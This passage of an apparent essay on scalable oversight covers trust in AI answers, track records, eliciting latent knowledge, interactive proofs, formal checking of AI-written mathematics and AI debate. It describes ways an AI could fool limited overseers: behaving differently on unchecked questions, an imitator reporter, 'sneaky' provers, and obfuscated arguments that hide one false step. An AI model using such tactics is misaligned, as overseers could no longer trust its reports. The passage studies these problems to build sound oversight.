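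Mizrahi rejects the proposal with two arguments. The first is that language models are "bullshit machines", a term that goes back to Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for the truth. The second is that they cannot take responsibility for their outputs or be held accountable for them. Hauswald asks, in the title of a reply in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, why there should not be reliable bullshit machines. This is a good question, because people rightly trust thermometers, which have no concern for the truth either. But engineers know why a thermometer works and when it will stop working. Mizrahi's first argument is therefore strongest for questions unlike any the system has been tested on, where a speaker who cared about the truth might take extra care or admit ignorance.

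In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This seems too strong for beliefs, since a record of accurate answers is evidence whether or not anyone vouches for it. It is more plausible for actions that affect others, who may be entitled to an answer from someone if things go wrong.

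Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, dispute the claim that high accuracy obliges people to rely on a system's predictions. They argue that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack and intellectual abilities that they do not show. In their view, a person who uses such a system skilfully can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. The proposal depends on the human's understanding, so it helps least when the knowledge gap is widest and the user cannot follow the system's concepts.

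Much of this disagreement is about words. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, suggest that something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, would keep the old definitions and treat AI systems as if they were human witnesses wherever the comparison helps to answer a practical question. McMyler's work on human authority leads to a similar conclusion. He considers someone who follows a group of people to find a lecture room, and argues that she uses their behaviour as evidence although none of them has exercised authority over her. An overseer can likewise use a system's output as evidence without deciding whether the system believes anything, but she has to know how good that evidence is.

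### How a novice can tell

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could identify trustworthy human experts. His novice faces two experts who disagree about something she cannot judge. She can consider their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people say about their competence, signs of self-interest or bias, and their track records.

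Most of this evidence is weaker when the experts are AI systems. A fluent system can argue well for a wrong answer. Goldman warned that agreement from more people adds nothing if they merely repeat a guru's opinion, and the same is true of models that learned from the same data. Benchmark scores resemble credentials, but they cover the benchmark's questions, not necessarily the overseer's. A system's interests are hard to judge because they depend on what training rewarded. Grundmann's tests for laypeople, which Jäger describes, catch only the plainer failures, where other authorities disagree, the reasoning contains a logical mistake, or the claim has false implications in another field.

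That leaves the past record, which Goldman thought a novice could sometimes check even in a field she does not understand. She cannot follow the calculations that predict an eclipse, but she can see whether the sky goes dark on the day. An overseer can likewise check a system's forecast against what happened, or its repair by seeing whether the machine runs.

Suppose she checks 300 answers this way and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, this would happen about 5% of the time. She can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, she would need to check about 3,000 answers and find no errors.

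This bound applies only if the 300 were a random sample of the questions on which she will rely on the system. Such samples are rarely random, because people check the answers they can. If a tenth of the system's work is on questions nobody can check, it could get all of those wrong without changing the record, and its overall error rate could be close to 11%. A system might also behave differently on unchecked questions if it could tell when someone was likely to check its answer.

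An overseer's own judgements are a poor substitute for outcomes. Suppose she is right 75% of the time and counts the system as right whenever it agrees with her. A system that is right 95% of the time would then score 72.5%, a perfect one would score 75%, and one that always predicted her answer would score 100%.

### What the system knows and what it reports

The problem becomes more serious when her judgements train the system as well as grade it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe it in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report from the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through a camera. The system predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions. One sequence lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video looks fine, but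 to predict it correctly the system may need to represent the theft internally, and this is the latent knowledge that the people want.

They could try to find out what the system knows by training a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" For training, they use cases in which they are confident of the answer. Two quite different reporters would do well. One translates what the system represents about the diamond, while the other, an imitator, answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers match whenever the person is right, so correct training labels cannot distinguish them, and her incorrect labels favour the imitator. If she is wrong about 10 of 1,000 training cases, a perfectly truthful reporter matches 990 labels and the imitator matches all 1,000.

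The imitator fails Nozick's first condition in exactly the cases where people want a reporter. If the diamond were gone and the camera fooled, the imitator would still answer that the diamond was there. It could also have a flawless record on every question the overseer can judge for herself.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a training method that would work even in the worst case. One approach is to give the people who write the labels better tools, but some thefts may always be too subtle for these people to detect. Another is to penalise reporters that are complicated or slow, on the theory that imitating a person takes more work than answering truthfully. This fails if the system's concepts are so unlike human ones that translating them takes even more work. They describe a possible failure for each remedy they consider, which shows that training on human judgements offers no guarantee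 of a truthful reporter. It does not show how often training would produce an imitator.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the overseer's judgement can distinguish the two. If somebody opens the vault and finds it empty, the imitator's error is obvious. This is another reason to prefer outcomes to opinions when compiling a record, but outcomes don't help with questions whose answers never come to light or come too late.

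### What a reliable record justifies

A good record justifies accepting an answer if the question resembles those in the record and nothing suggests that this case is an exception. Whether to act on the answer also depends on the stakes. If 95% of a system's approvals are right, acting on them is worthwhile on average only while a wrong approval does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. In the 400-question example, the limit rises to 57 times when the overseer has independently reached the same answer and falls to about 6 when she has reached the opposite one. The best argument for the total evidence view is that her own opinion, though it hardly ever justifies reversing the system's answer, can determine whether the answer is safe to act on. Always deferring, which researchers can also use as a baseline in experiments, ignores that information.

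A system's track record does not explain the reasons for any particular answer. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between justification that comes from a reliable source and justification that a person can reflect on and defend, and finds that language models approximate only the first kind. An overseer who relies on the first kind alone can say how often the system has been right, but not where it will stop being reliable.

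## Checking parts of a claim without understanding the whole

A track record describes a system's answers in general, but an overseer can also test a particular answer, and she may not have to test all of it. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how much of a claim a weak checker must examine before relying on it.

### A strong prover and a weak verifier

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the interactive proof in 1985. In it, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with modest computing power that a statement is true. The verifier does not trust the prover, so she asks him questions, usually partly random, and checks his answers before accepting or rejecting the statement. The procedure is complete if she nearly always accepts a true statement from an honest prover. It is sound if she rarely accepts a false one, whatever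 the prover does.

In a common classroom example, the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to her. The prover says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. He always knows if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess, and his chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers therefore give her strong evidence that the colours differ, even though she still cannot see the difference.

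Adi Shamir later proved that every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. But these results assume that the problem is stated exactly and that the verifier never makes a mistake, and often neither is true in human oversight.

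### Reviewing a claim in rounds

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cast a person as the verifier and a language model as the prover. In their main example, the model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet. Each session must take place when its speakers and room are available, and overlapping sessions can't share a speaker or room. In each round, she draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.

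The reviewer rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check adds evidence, and she accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a threshold she fixed in advance. If she runs out of rounds first, she rejects it, so the model gains nothing by stalling. She may ask for clarification at any time, but the answers don't count as evidence.

Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth. The first, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a check that the overseer performs correctly. The second, c, is a lower limit on the chance that she performs it correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check she performs incorrectly, so its chance of passing any one check is at most p = 1 − c(1 − q). If q is 0.5 and c is 0.98, p is 0.51.

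The evidence value starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/p, and a failed check sets it to zero. If she will tolerate a 5% risk of accepting a false claim, she accepts when the value reaches 20. The first theorem guarantees that her risk stays within 5%, however the model adapts its answers. When the claim is false, each check is passed with probability at most p, so the evidence value does not grow on average. Similarly, a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only games that don't favour her has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins.

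The second theorem concerns true claims and, unlike the first, requires a cooperative model. If the model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, she accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the rounds needed to reach the threshold. Each extra round therefore protects her against false claims but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.2, and her reliability c starts at 98.5% and falls by a tenth of a percentage point each round as she tires. If she wants to accept at most 10% of false claims and reject at most 20% of true ones, any review of 2 to 11 rounds meets both targets. For some claims, no number of rounds does.

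An organiser will also want to follow up on entries that look suspicious. She can do this without losing the guarantee if every round has a fixed chance of a random check. Only that chance counts towards the guarantee, so if she checks at random a fifth of the time, each pass provides roughly a fifth of the evidence it would if every check were random.

The guarantee depends on both q and c. Random selection from a complete list can establish q, but c is harder to establish because it has to hold after every possible conversation, including one in which the model gives accurate but confusing answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate across participants does not establish c.

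### When a few checks are enough

Suppose the schedule violates one of its 20 requirements. A random check finds the violation with probability 1/20, so the false claim passes n checks with probability 0.95 to the power n. The organiser would need 59 random checks to have at least a 95% chance of finding the violation, but she could check the whole list in 20. Even if she avoided repeats, she would need to check 19 requirements to have a 95% chance.

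A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 does much better. A system claims that C is the product of two matrices, A and B. The verifier picks a random column t of zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the final column with C times t. If C is correct, the two columns always match.

Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system's answer, C, has 51 as its last entry. With t = (0, 1), the verifier gets (22, 50) from A and B but (22, 51) from C, which exposes the error. With t = (1, 0), she gets (19, 43) both times and misses it. Two of the four possible columns reveal the error.

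A wrong product of any size fails the check for at least half of the possible columns t. If the other digits of t stay fixed, changing the digit that multiplies a wrong entry from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in that row, so the gap cannot be zero for both values. Each round therefore at least halves the chance of missing an error, and after five rounds that chance is at most about 3%. For 20-by-20 matrices, five rounds take 11,700 arithmetic operations, compared with 15,600 for direct multiplication. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, they take about 30 million, compared with about 2 billion.

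The table covers cases between these two and beyond the schedule. Its last column assumes that the verifier does each check correctly 98% of the time and that any mistake makes a true claim fail.

| Share of possible checks that a false claim fails | Rounds needed to bring false acceptance below 5% | Chance that a true claim survives them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Freivalds' test) | 5 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 14 | 0.75 |
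| 10% | 29 | 0.56 |
| 5% (the schedule) | 59 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 299 | 0.002 |

Partial checking saves work only when a false claim must fail many of the possible checks. An error in one entry of a matrix causes half of all possible tests to fail, while a conflict in a schedule causes only one to fail. Many of the outputs that worry overseers are more like the schedule. For example, one clause can defeat the purpose of a contract thousands of pages long, and someone who checks a random sample of clauses will probably miss it.

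Zhang and colleagues reach the same result with a ten-session schedule that has 100 requirements. If the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly, she needs 332 passes in a row. If she also makes random checks only a fifth of the time, she needs 1,663, and by their bound the chance that a true claim survives all of them is below 10⁻⁷⁶.

Some of this damage comes from the rule that one failure ends the review. If the organiser repeated every failed check and rejected the claim only after a second failure, she would still have to do 59 rounds, but a true claim would pass them all with probability 0.98, provided that her mistakes on the two attempts were independent.

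Small checks may be easier to carry out than one complete check, even when they are less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues compare direct multiplication of two 20-by-20 matrices with five rounds of Freivalds' test, giving the verifier the same total effort for each. The chance of accepting a wrong product is guaranteed to be at most 6.2% with direct multiplication and 3.3% with the five rounds. But they chose the figures for mental load themselves, and when they halve the load of direct multiplication, its limit falls to 3.4% and the advantage of the small checks nearly disappears. A 2020 study with human judges, which Zhang and colleagues cite, also gives some reason for caution. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

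### Simulations without people

In the paper's own experiments, one language model answered multiple-choice questions and broke each answer into checkable subclaims, which a second model accepted, rejected or challenged. No human took part. The experiments tested whether answers that the second model accepted, and that the first had never changed, were right more often than the rest.

Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 answer 198 graduate-level science questions and the smaller Haiku 4.5 check the answers. Of the answers that were accepted and left unchanged, 93.5% were right, compared with 51.1% of the others. A pair of GPT models showed a similar gap, while a Gemini pair showed a small one that could be due to chance. When Sonnet was told to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 when Sonnet was also told that its checker was a smaller model.

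The same pair did badly on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test. Haiku accepted 134 of 417 wrong first answers (32%) unchanged and only 24 of 96 right ones (25%). The first answers it accepted were slightly less likely to be right than first answers overall (about 15% compared with 19%). When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5, it accepted 73% of the right first answers and 37% of the wrong ones.

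These results don't test the theorems, because the checking model chose its own questions and had no evidence threshold. But they suggest that free questioning can't replace checks with a known chance of exposing an error. A verifier who doesn't understand the subject may challenge the parts she can follow and accept the rest.

### When the claim depends on human judgement

The classical theory applies to claims whose truth a computation can settle. People have to judge whether a contract clause is fair, and a computer can consult their judgement but not reproduce it. Theorists treat such a source as an oracle, which a procedure can query without access to how it works. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover interactive proof covers every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on all of the oracle's answers being correct, the verifier has to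 check every one.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows how to check a robust computation by asking a human only a few of the questions it depends on. A computation is robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the human judgements it uses are wrong. The system produces the full list of questions and answers, and sends the verifier a checksum that ties it to that list. The verifier then asks to see a few randomly chosen entries and puts those questions to a human. If the list contains more wrong answers than the computation can tolerate, a modest sample will probably include one. If it contains fewer, the result is correct anyway. The number of questions the human must answer therefore depends mainly on what fraction of errors the computation tolerates, not on how many judgements it uses. When later questions depend on earlier answers, the system must also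 prove that it asked the right questions, and much of the paper is about how to do this.

If the claim is robust, a system has to falsify many answers to reach a false conclusion, which is not true of the schedule. Chen and colleagues think many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority view. This would protect against a careless reader, but it would not help with their example of a legal contract, in which every passage has to be right. If three lawyers judged each of 5,000 clauses, two wrong answers out of 15,000 could still hide a fatal clause.

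Their other method requires the oracle to behave like a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at nearly every point, so the verifier needs to query the oracle only once. Engineers can encode a database in this form, but it is hard to see how anyone could encode a person's judgement this way.

### Outputs written to be checked

A system can also write its answers in a way that makes them easier to check. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an AI system's explanations improve human decisions only when they make its recommendation easier to verify. For example, if a system advises a bank to refuse a loan and points to a missed payment on a particular date, the loan officer can look it up. She would have nothing to test if the system only explained that income and payment history weighed heavily. Zhang and colleagues adopt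 this criterion, so their method doesn't depend on whether an explanation reflects how the system actually reached its answer.

Developers can train for this property, which researchers call legibility. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used school mathematics problems, with a small model as the verifier and larger ones as provers. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for incorrect solutions that fooled the verifier. The researchers repeated this over several rounds, so the verifier trained on more and more convincing incorrect solutions. The helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

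As training went on, people working under a time limit also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. A developer who trains both must therefore be sure which one she releases, because a reader cannot tell which one wrote a solution from how clear it seems. The prover trained for legibility also solved somewhat fewer problems than one rewarded only for correct answers. In terms of the economic models of communication, this training raises the sender's stake in being understood but lowers the quality of what he has to communicate.

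Later work has tried to derive guarantees from such games. Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) study when the games' equilibria correspond to valid proof systems. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2025) train a model to prove each answer, at the time it gives it, to a fixed, hand-written verifier. Zhang and colleagues explain that the verifier's protection against false answers holds for every prover, while the model's success in proving true ones is an average over many questions. A user would sometimes get no proof, but would rarely get a convincing proof of something false. The method works only for questions that already have an interactive proof.

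### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians can also have a machine check every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of them produced by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%.

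A written proof is like the schedule because one false step can ruin it and may be visible in only one place. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. A reader who sampled a few lines from each paper would have had little chance of finding the sign error.

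According to documentation cited in *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs in steps so small that a computer can check each one. The checking program is itself small enough for people to audit, so the overseer doesn't have to trust the model or follow its argument. Using a computer also avoids the errors a tired person would make over hundreds of checks. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable. He is most concerned about the larger group without Lean proofs, and expects some of those to contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

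Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372. That share also matters for checking, because a counterexample refutes a general claim with a single case, and a reader may be able to test that case without knowing how the model found it.

### What a formal proof leaves to the overseer

Lean checks that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but it cannot check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) lists the ways a formal statement can differ from the intended one. The code may define a term in an unusual way or leave out an assumption. It may also set conditions that nothing can satisfy, so the theorem is true only because it applies to nothing. Small conventions can also change a statement's meaning. For natural numbers, Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied symbol by symbol may not mean what it meant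 on paper.

Some failures are easier to find because software can search for them. Lean, for example, has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a file compile with a result still unproved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents a tool that takes a theorem's proof status from Lean and uses a language model only to compare the theorem's wording with the paper's. The model may misjudge the wording, but it cannot mark an unproved result as proved.

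Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the original claim. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026), language models wrote all of the Lean code for a theorem about interactive proofs with quantum provers. The human team and an author of the original paper then audited the main statement and every definition it used, down to Lean's basic terms. They could do this without following the proof, and it is much less work than checking the proof, but it requires someone who knows exactly what the theorem is supposed to say. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

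A formal proof may also not show the overseer why the result is true. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they differ. At one point the paper relies on a result from the literature that the Lean proof does not use. *Studying proof data with proof theory* describes another example, an estimate that needs four extra derivatives in the paper and five in Lean.

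Hansen thinks that the Lean code probably contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If the paper and the code contain different proofs, the result may be correct, but someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds is reading an argument that Lean never checked. *Unit* (2026) proposes a proof checker that helps readers compare parts of the text and the code by matching each named idea and intermediate claim in the text with its counterpart in the code. It does not claim to establish that the two arguments are the same.

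Many of the October manuscripts are also hard to read. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and could not understand it, despite his expertise in the field.

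Formal checking is getting much faster. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days in the summer of 2026 to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in about 13 million lines of code. By November, Anthropic said that the same job took 30 hours. Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. The company says it found 96 errors, all minor, in 47 published papers along the way. If this continues, a missing Lean proof will become a reason for suspicion, and most of the remaining work will be reading statements and explaining proofs.

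Understanding a result can also reveal its significance. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, relaying a New Scientist report of 4 December 2026, describes an OpenAI paper that solved a harder problem about Boolean circuits than the one the model had been given. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed this. Even a thorough check of the original claim would not have revealed it.

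## Debate: rival systems look for the flaws and a person judges

An organiser who checks the conference schedule at random finds its one conflict once in twenty tries. A second AI system that had compared the whole schedule with the records could point her to the conflict, and she would have to check only that entry. In debate, the systems likewise state the reasons, choose what to examine and look for faults in each other's case, while the person judges only the point on which the systems still disagree.

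### The game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner using a given criterion, such as which system said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, meaning one system's gain is the other's loss, and training strengthens whatever behaviour wins.

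This reward gives each system a reason to expose the other's errors. Milgrom and Roberts thought an ill-informed receiver might need this kind of opposition. Rewarding both systems for seeming honest would weaken that opposition, since they could then agree on a consistent lie. Still, neither system has to lie, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks where to go on holiday. One system answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second responds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one system predicts that another statement won't change the judge's mind. It should not end as soon as the judge feels sure, because she might feel sure of Bali after the second statement, since it sounds warmer,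 and then of Alaska after the third.

Some of the rules would seem odd in a conversation between people. If the first system switches from Alaska to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was enough to show that Alaska was not the best answer. One demonstrated flaw also defeats an argument, whatever its other merits. These rules keep the debate short. It follows a single path through a tree of possible arguments far too large to show anyone. That path is good evidence about the rest of the tree only if both systems chose their strongest move at every turn.

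The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest comparing debate designs by measuring how accurate the most persuasive answer is.

### How far a limited judge can reach

Counting prime numbers shows how a short exchange can settle a long argument. A system claims that there are 173 primes from 1 to 1,024. The true number is 172, so the system has misclassified one of the 1,024 numbers. The critic asks how many of the primes are in the first half, up to 512. The system correctly says 97, but this commits it to 76 in the second half, where there are only 75. The critic points to the second half, the system splits that count in two, and they continue. After ten rounds they are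 arguing about a single number, 1,003, which the system counted as prime. To rule against the system, the judge only has to add a few pairs of numbers and check that 17 times 59 is 1,003.

Any 1,024-step argument can be handled in the same way if the system can state what it has established halfway through and an honest critic can always tell which half contains the error. Doubling the length adds one round, so a million steps take about twenty rounds. If every step is sound, a dishonest critic gains nothing, because the step it finally disputes will be sound.

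Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, which means its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. The work of an exhaustive search, by contrast, may double with every symbol added. Alone, this judge can answer only questions that are solvable in polynomial time. If one system may offer a solution, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a sudoku. If a second system may reply, the judge can settle whether some move works against every possible reply. If the number of turns may also grow polynomially, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of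 memory, however long the computation takes.

Interactive proofs use only one prover and cover the same class of problems as debate, but the standard method works by turning the problem into algebra. Debate only requires a judge who rules correctly on the last step.

The theorem also assumes optimal play by systems with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy rather than a forecast. They note that training may not find optimal play, and describe a possible cycle in which both systems learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies for lack of practice, and whichever starts lying again then wins.

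### Errors that neither system can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on trials in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the meaning of their words halfway through, so the researchers revised the rules to stop them. For AI debaters, one of these rules requires saving a copy of a system whenever it makes a statement. Its opponent can question the copy later, and since the copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, it can't adjust its definitions to suit. In theory, this cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to some questions whose proofs are exponentially long.

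One dishonest tactic kept working despite every change to the rules. The debater built a long argument in which one step was false, but neither side knew which. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. A system has to defend a false claim, F. It picks a statement A that neither system can settle, for instance that some remote digit of pi is even. It then asserts A, and it also asserts that either A is false or F is true. Together the two assertions imply F, and exactly one of them is false, the first if the digit is odd and the second if it is even. The critic knows that F is false, so it knows that one of the assertions is false, but it can only guess which. The system can split each assertion again the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. After ten rounds it is defending 1,024 statements,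 of which exactly one is false.

A critic who has to guess the right half ten times in a row succeeds once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge examines a true statement and rules in favour of the false claim. The systems would need more than 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of reaching the false statement, so the judge would do better to read all 1,024 statements.

The judge could instead believe a critic who says that the argument contains an error it cannot locate. But a dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument, so if she believed such claims, every long argument would lose. She can hardly tell the two cases apart, because every step holds in a sound argument and 1,023 out of 1,024 hold in the obfuscated one.

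A judge may sometimes be able to recognise the trick. A quick test proves that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography, can be divided by smaller numbers, without revealing which. A dishonest system could claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. To say which claim is false, the critic would need to find the factors, which is far beyond current methods. Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this argument, since finding the factors is much harder than proving that the test works. They found no comparable sign in the physics debates, where honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest arguments, each less than half written out, already contained about 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

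The difficulty is worst when the layperson lacks the expert's concepts. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of something because of concepts and instincts she acquired over years of practice. If her case is rewritten in steps that a layperson can check, it may become enormous and look nothing like the way she thinks, so her expertise no longer helps her find a mistake in it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if it is small enough to search for errors, or robust enough to fail only if it contains many of them.

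### Debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the systems have unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest system does little more work than it would need to solve the problem alone, and a dishonest one gains nothing from far more computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. Developers could then train a system to write whole contracts while showing a person only a few sentences from each.

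For debate to work, the honest system must be able to carry out the entire computation in steps a human could judge. It can then redo its opponent's work and find the first step that differs, so the opponent can't hide an error that could be found only by guessing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that this condition is demanding because a system may reach its answer in a short computation but be unable to write out the much longer version in steps a human could judge.

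In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers address those cases with a protocol in which the critic does not have to find the false step. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim. In the 1,024-statement example, the estimator can give each statement a probability of about 99.9%. If the prover doesn't know where the error is either, it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong, so it gains nothing from making an argument whose error neither system can find.

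In return, the protocol requires stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the estimates are slightly wrong. A chain of 1,024 statements that must all be true is not stable. If each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are is only a little over a third. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so the systems may still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. Each dishonest strategy has an honest reply that beats it, but that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways, which makes it harder to learn.

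*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes these last two weaknesses for the same class of arguments. In the paper's example, a system defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose the system says that 66 of the 99 papers do. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 do, so the system has misdescribed at least 17 of the 66. A critic who picks one of the 66 at random has better than a one-in-four chance of exposing a false entry. If the system had said that only 50 of the 99 supported the assumption, one false entry could have overturned its conclusion. In that case, the critic may object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, and the system loses even if its claim is true.

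The critic's strategy is now simple and works against any opponent, on every question, but its chance of success shrinks as the debate goes deeper. If the systems argue about each paper in the same way, and so on through five levels, a critic with a one-in-four chance at each level reaches a false claim about once in 1,024 debates. That still takes far less work than checking every claim at the fifth level, which would contain about 9.5 billion. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such arguments if it uses no information about human judgement except the answers people give.

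They consider the ban on sensitive arguments natural, because a conclusion that fails when one imprecise judgement changes deserves suspicion. The ban generalises the robustness that Chen and colleagues require when a single system proves its claim. It suits a survey of the literature, but a system that truthfully defended a long contract clause by clause would lose under these rules.

### How many human judgements a debate needs

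In the prime-number debate, the judge saw very little of the count. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies how little a judge needs to read. It defines Debate Query Complexity as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no entries, that she must look up to decide correctly.

In one protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the first system writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the second names a step that does not follow from its inputs. With 1,024 steps, the judge can decide by reading thirteen bits: ten to identify the step, one for its claimed result and two for its inputs. The researchers prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

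They put the requirement at about 20 bits for a question a million bits long. That is the minimum when the answer depends on the whole question, and choosing the bits at random would save at most three. A long computation may need more. The formula behind the figure of thirteen gives up to 43 bits for a computation of a trillion steps.

These numbers are a poor guide to how long a person would take. The judge uses ten of the thirteen bits only to find the right step, and the other three to make one judgement about it. That judgement takes a moment in a logical circuit, but could take a lawyer all day in a dispute about whether a contract clause is fair. The proofs also assume unlimited debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the savings remain when the debaters are limited or the judge has to consult human values.

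### When the judge is wrong

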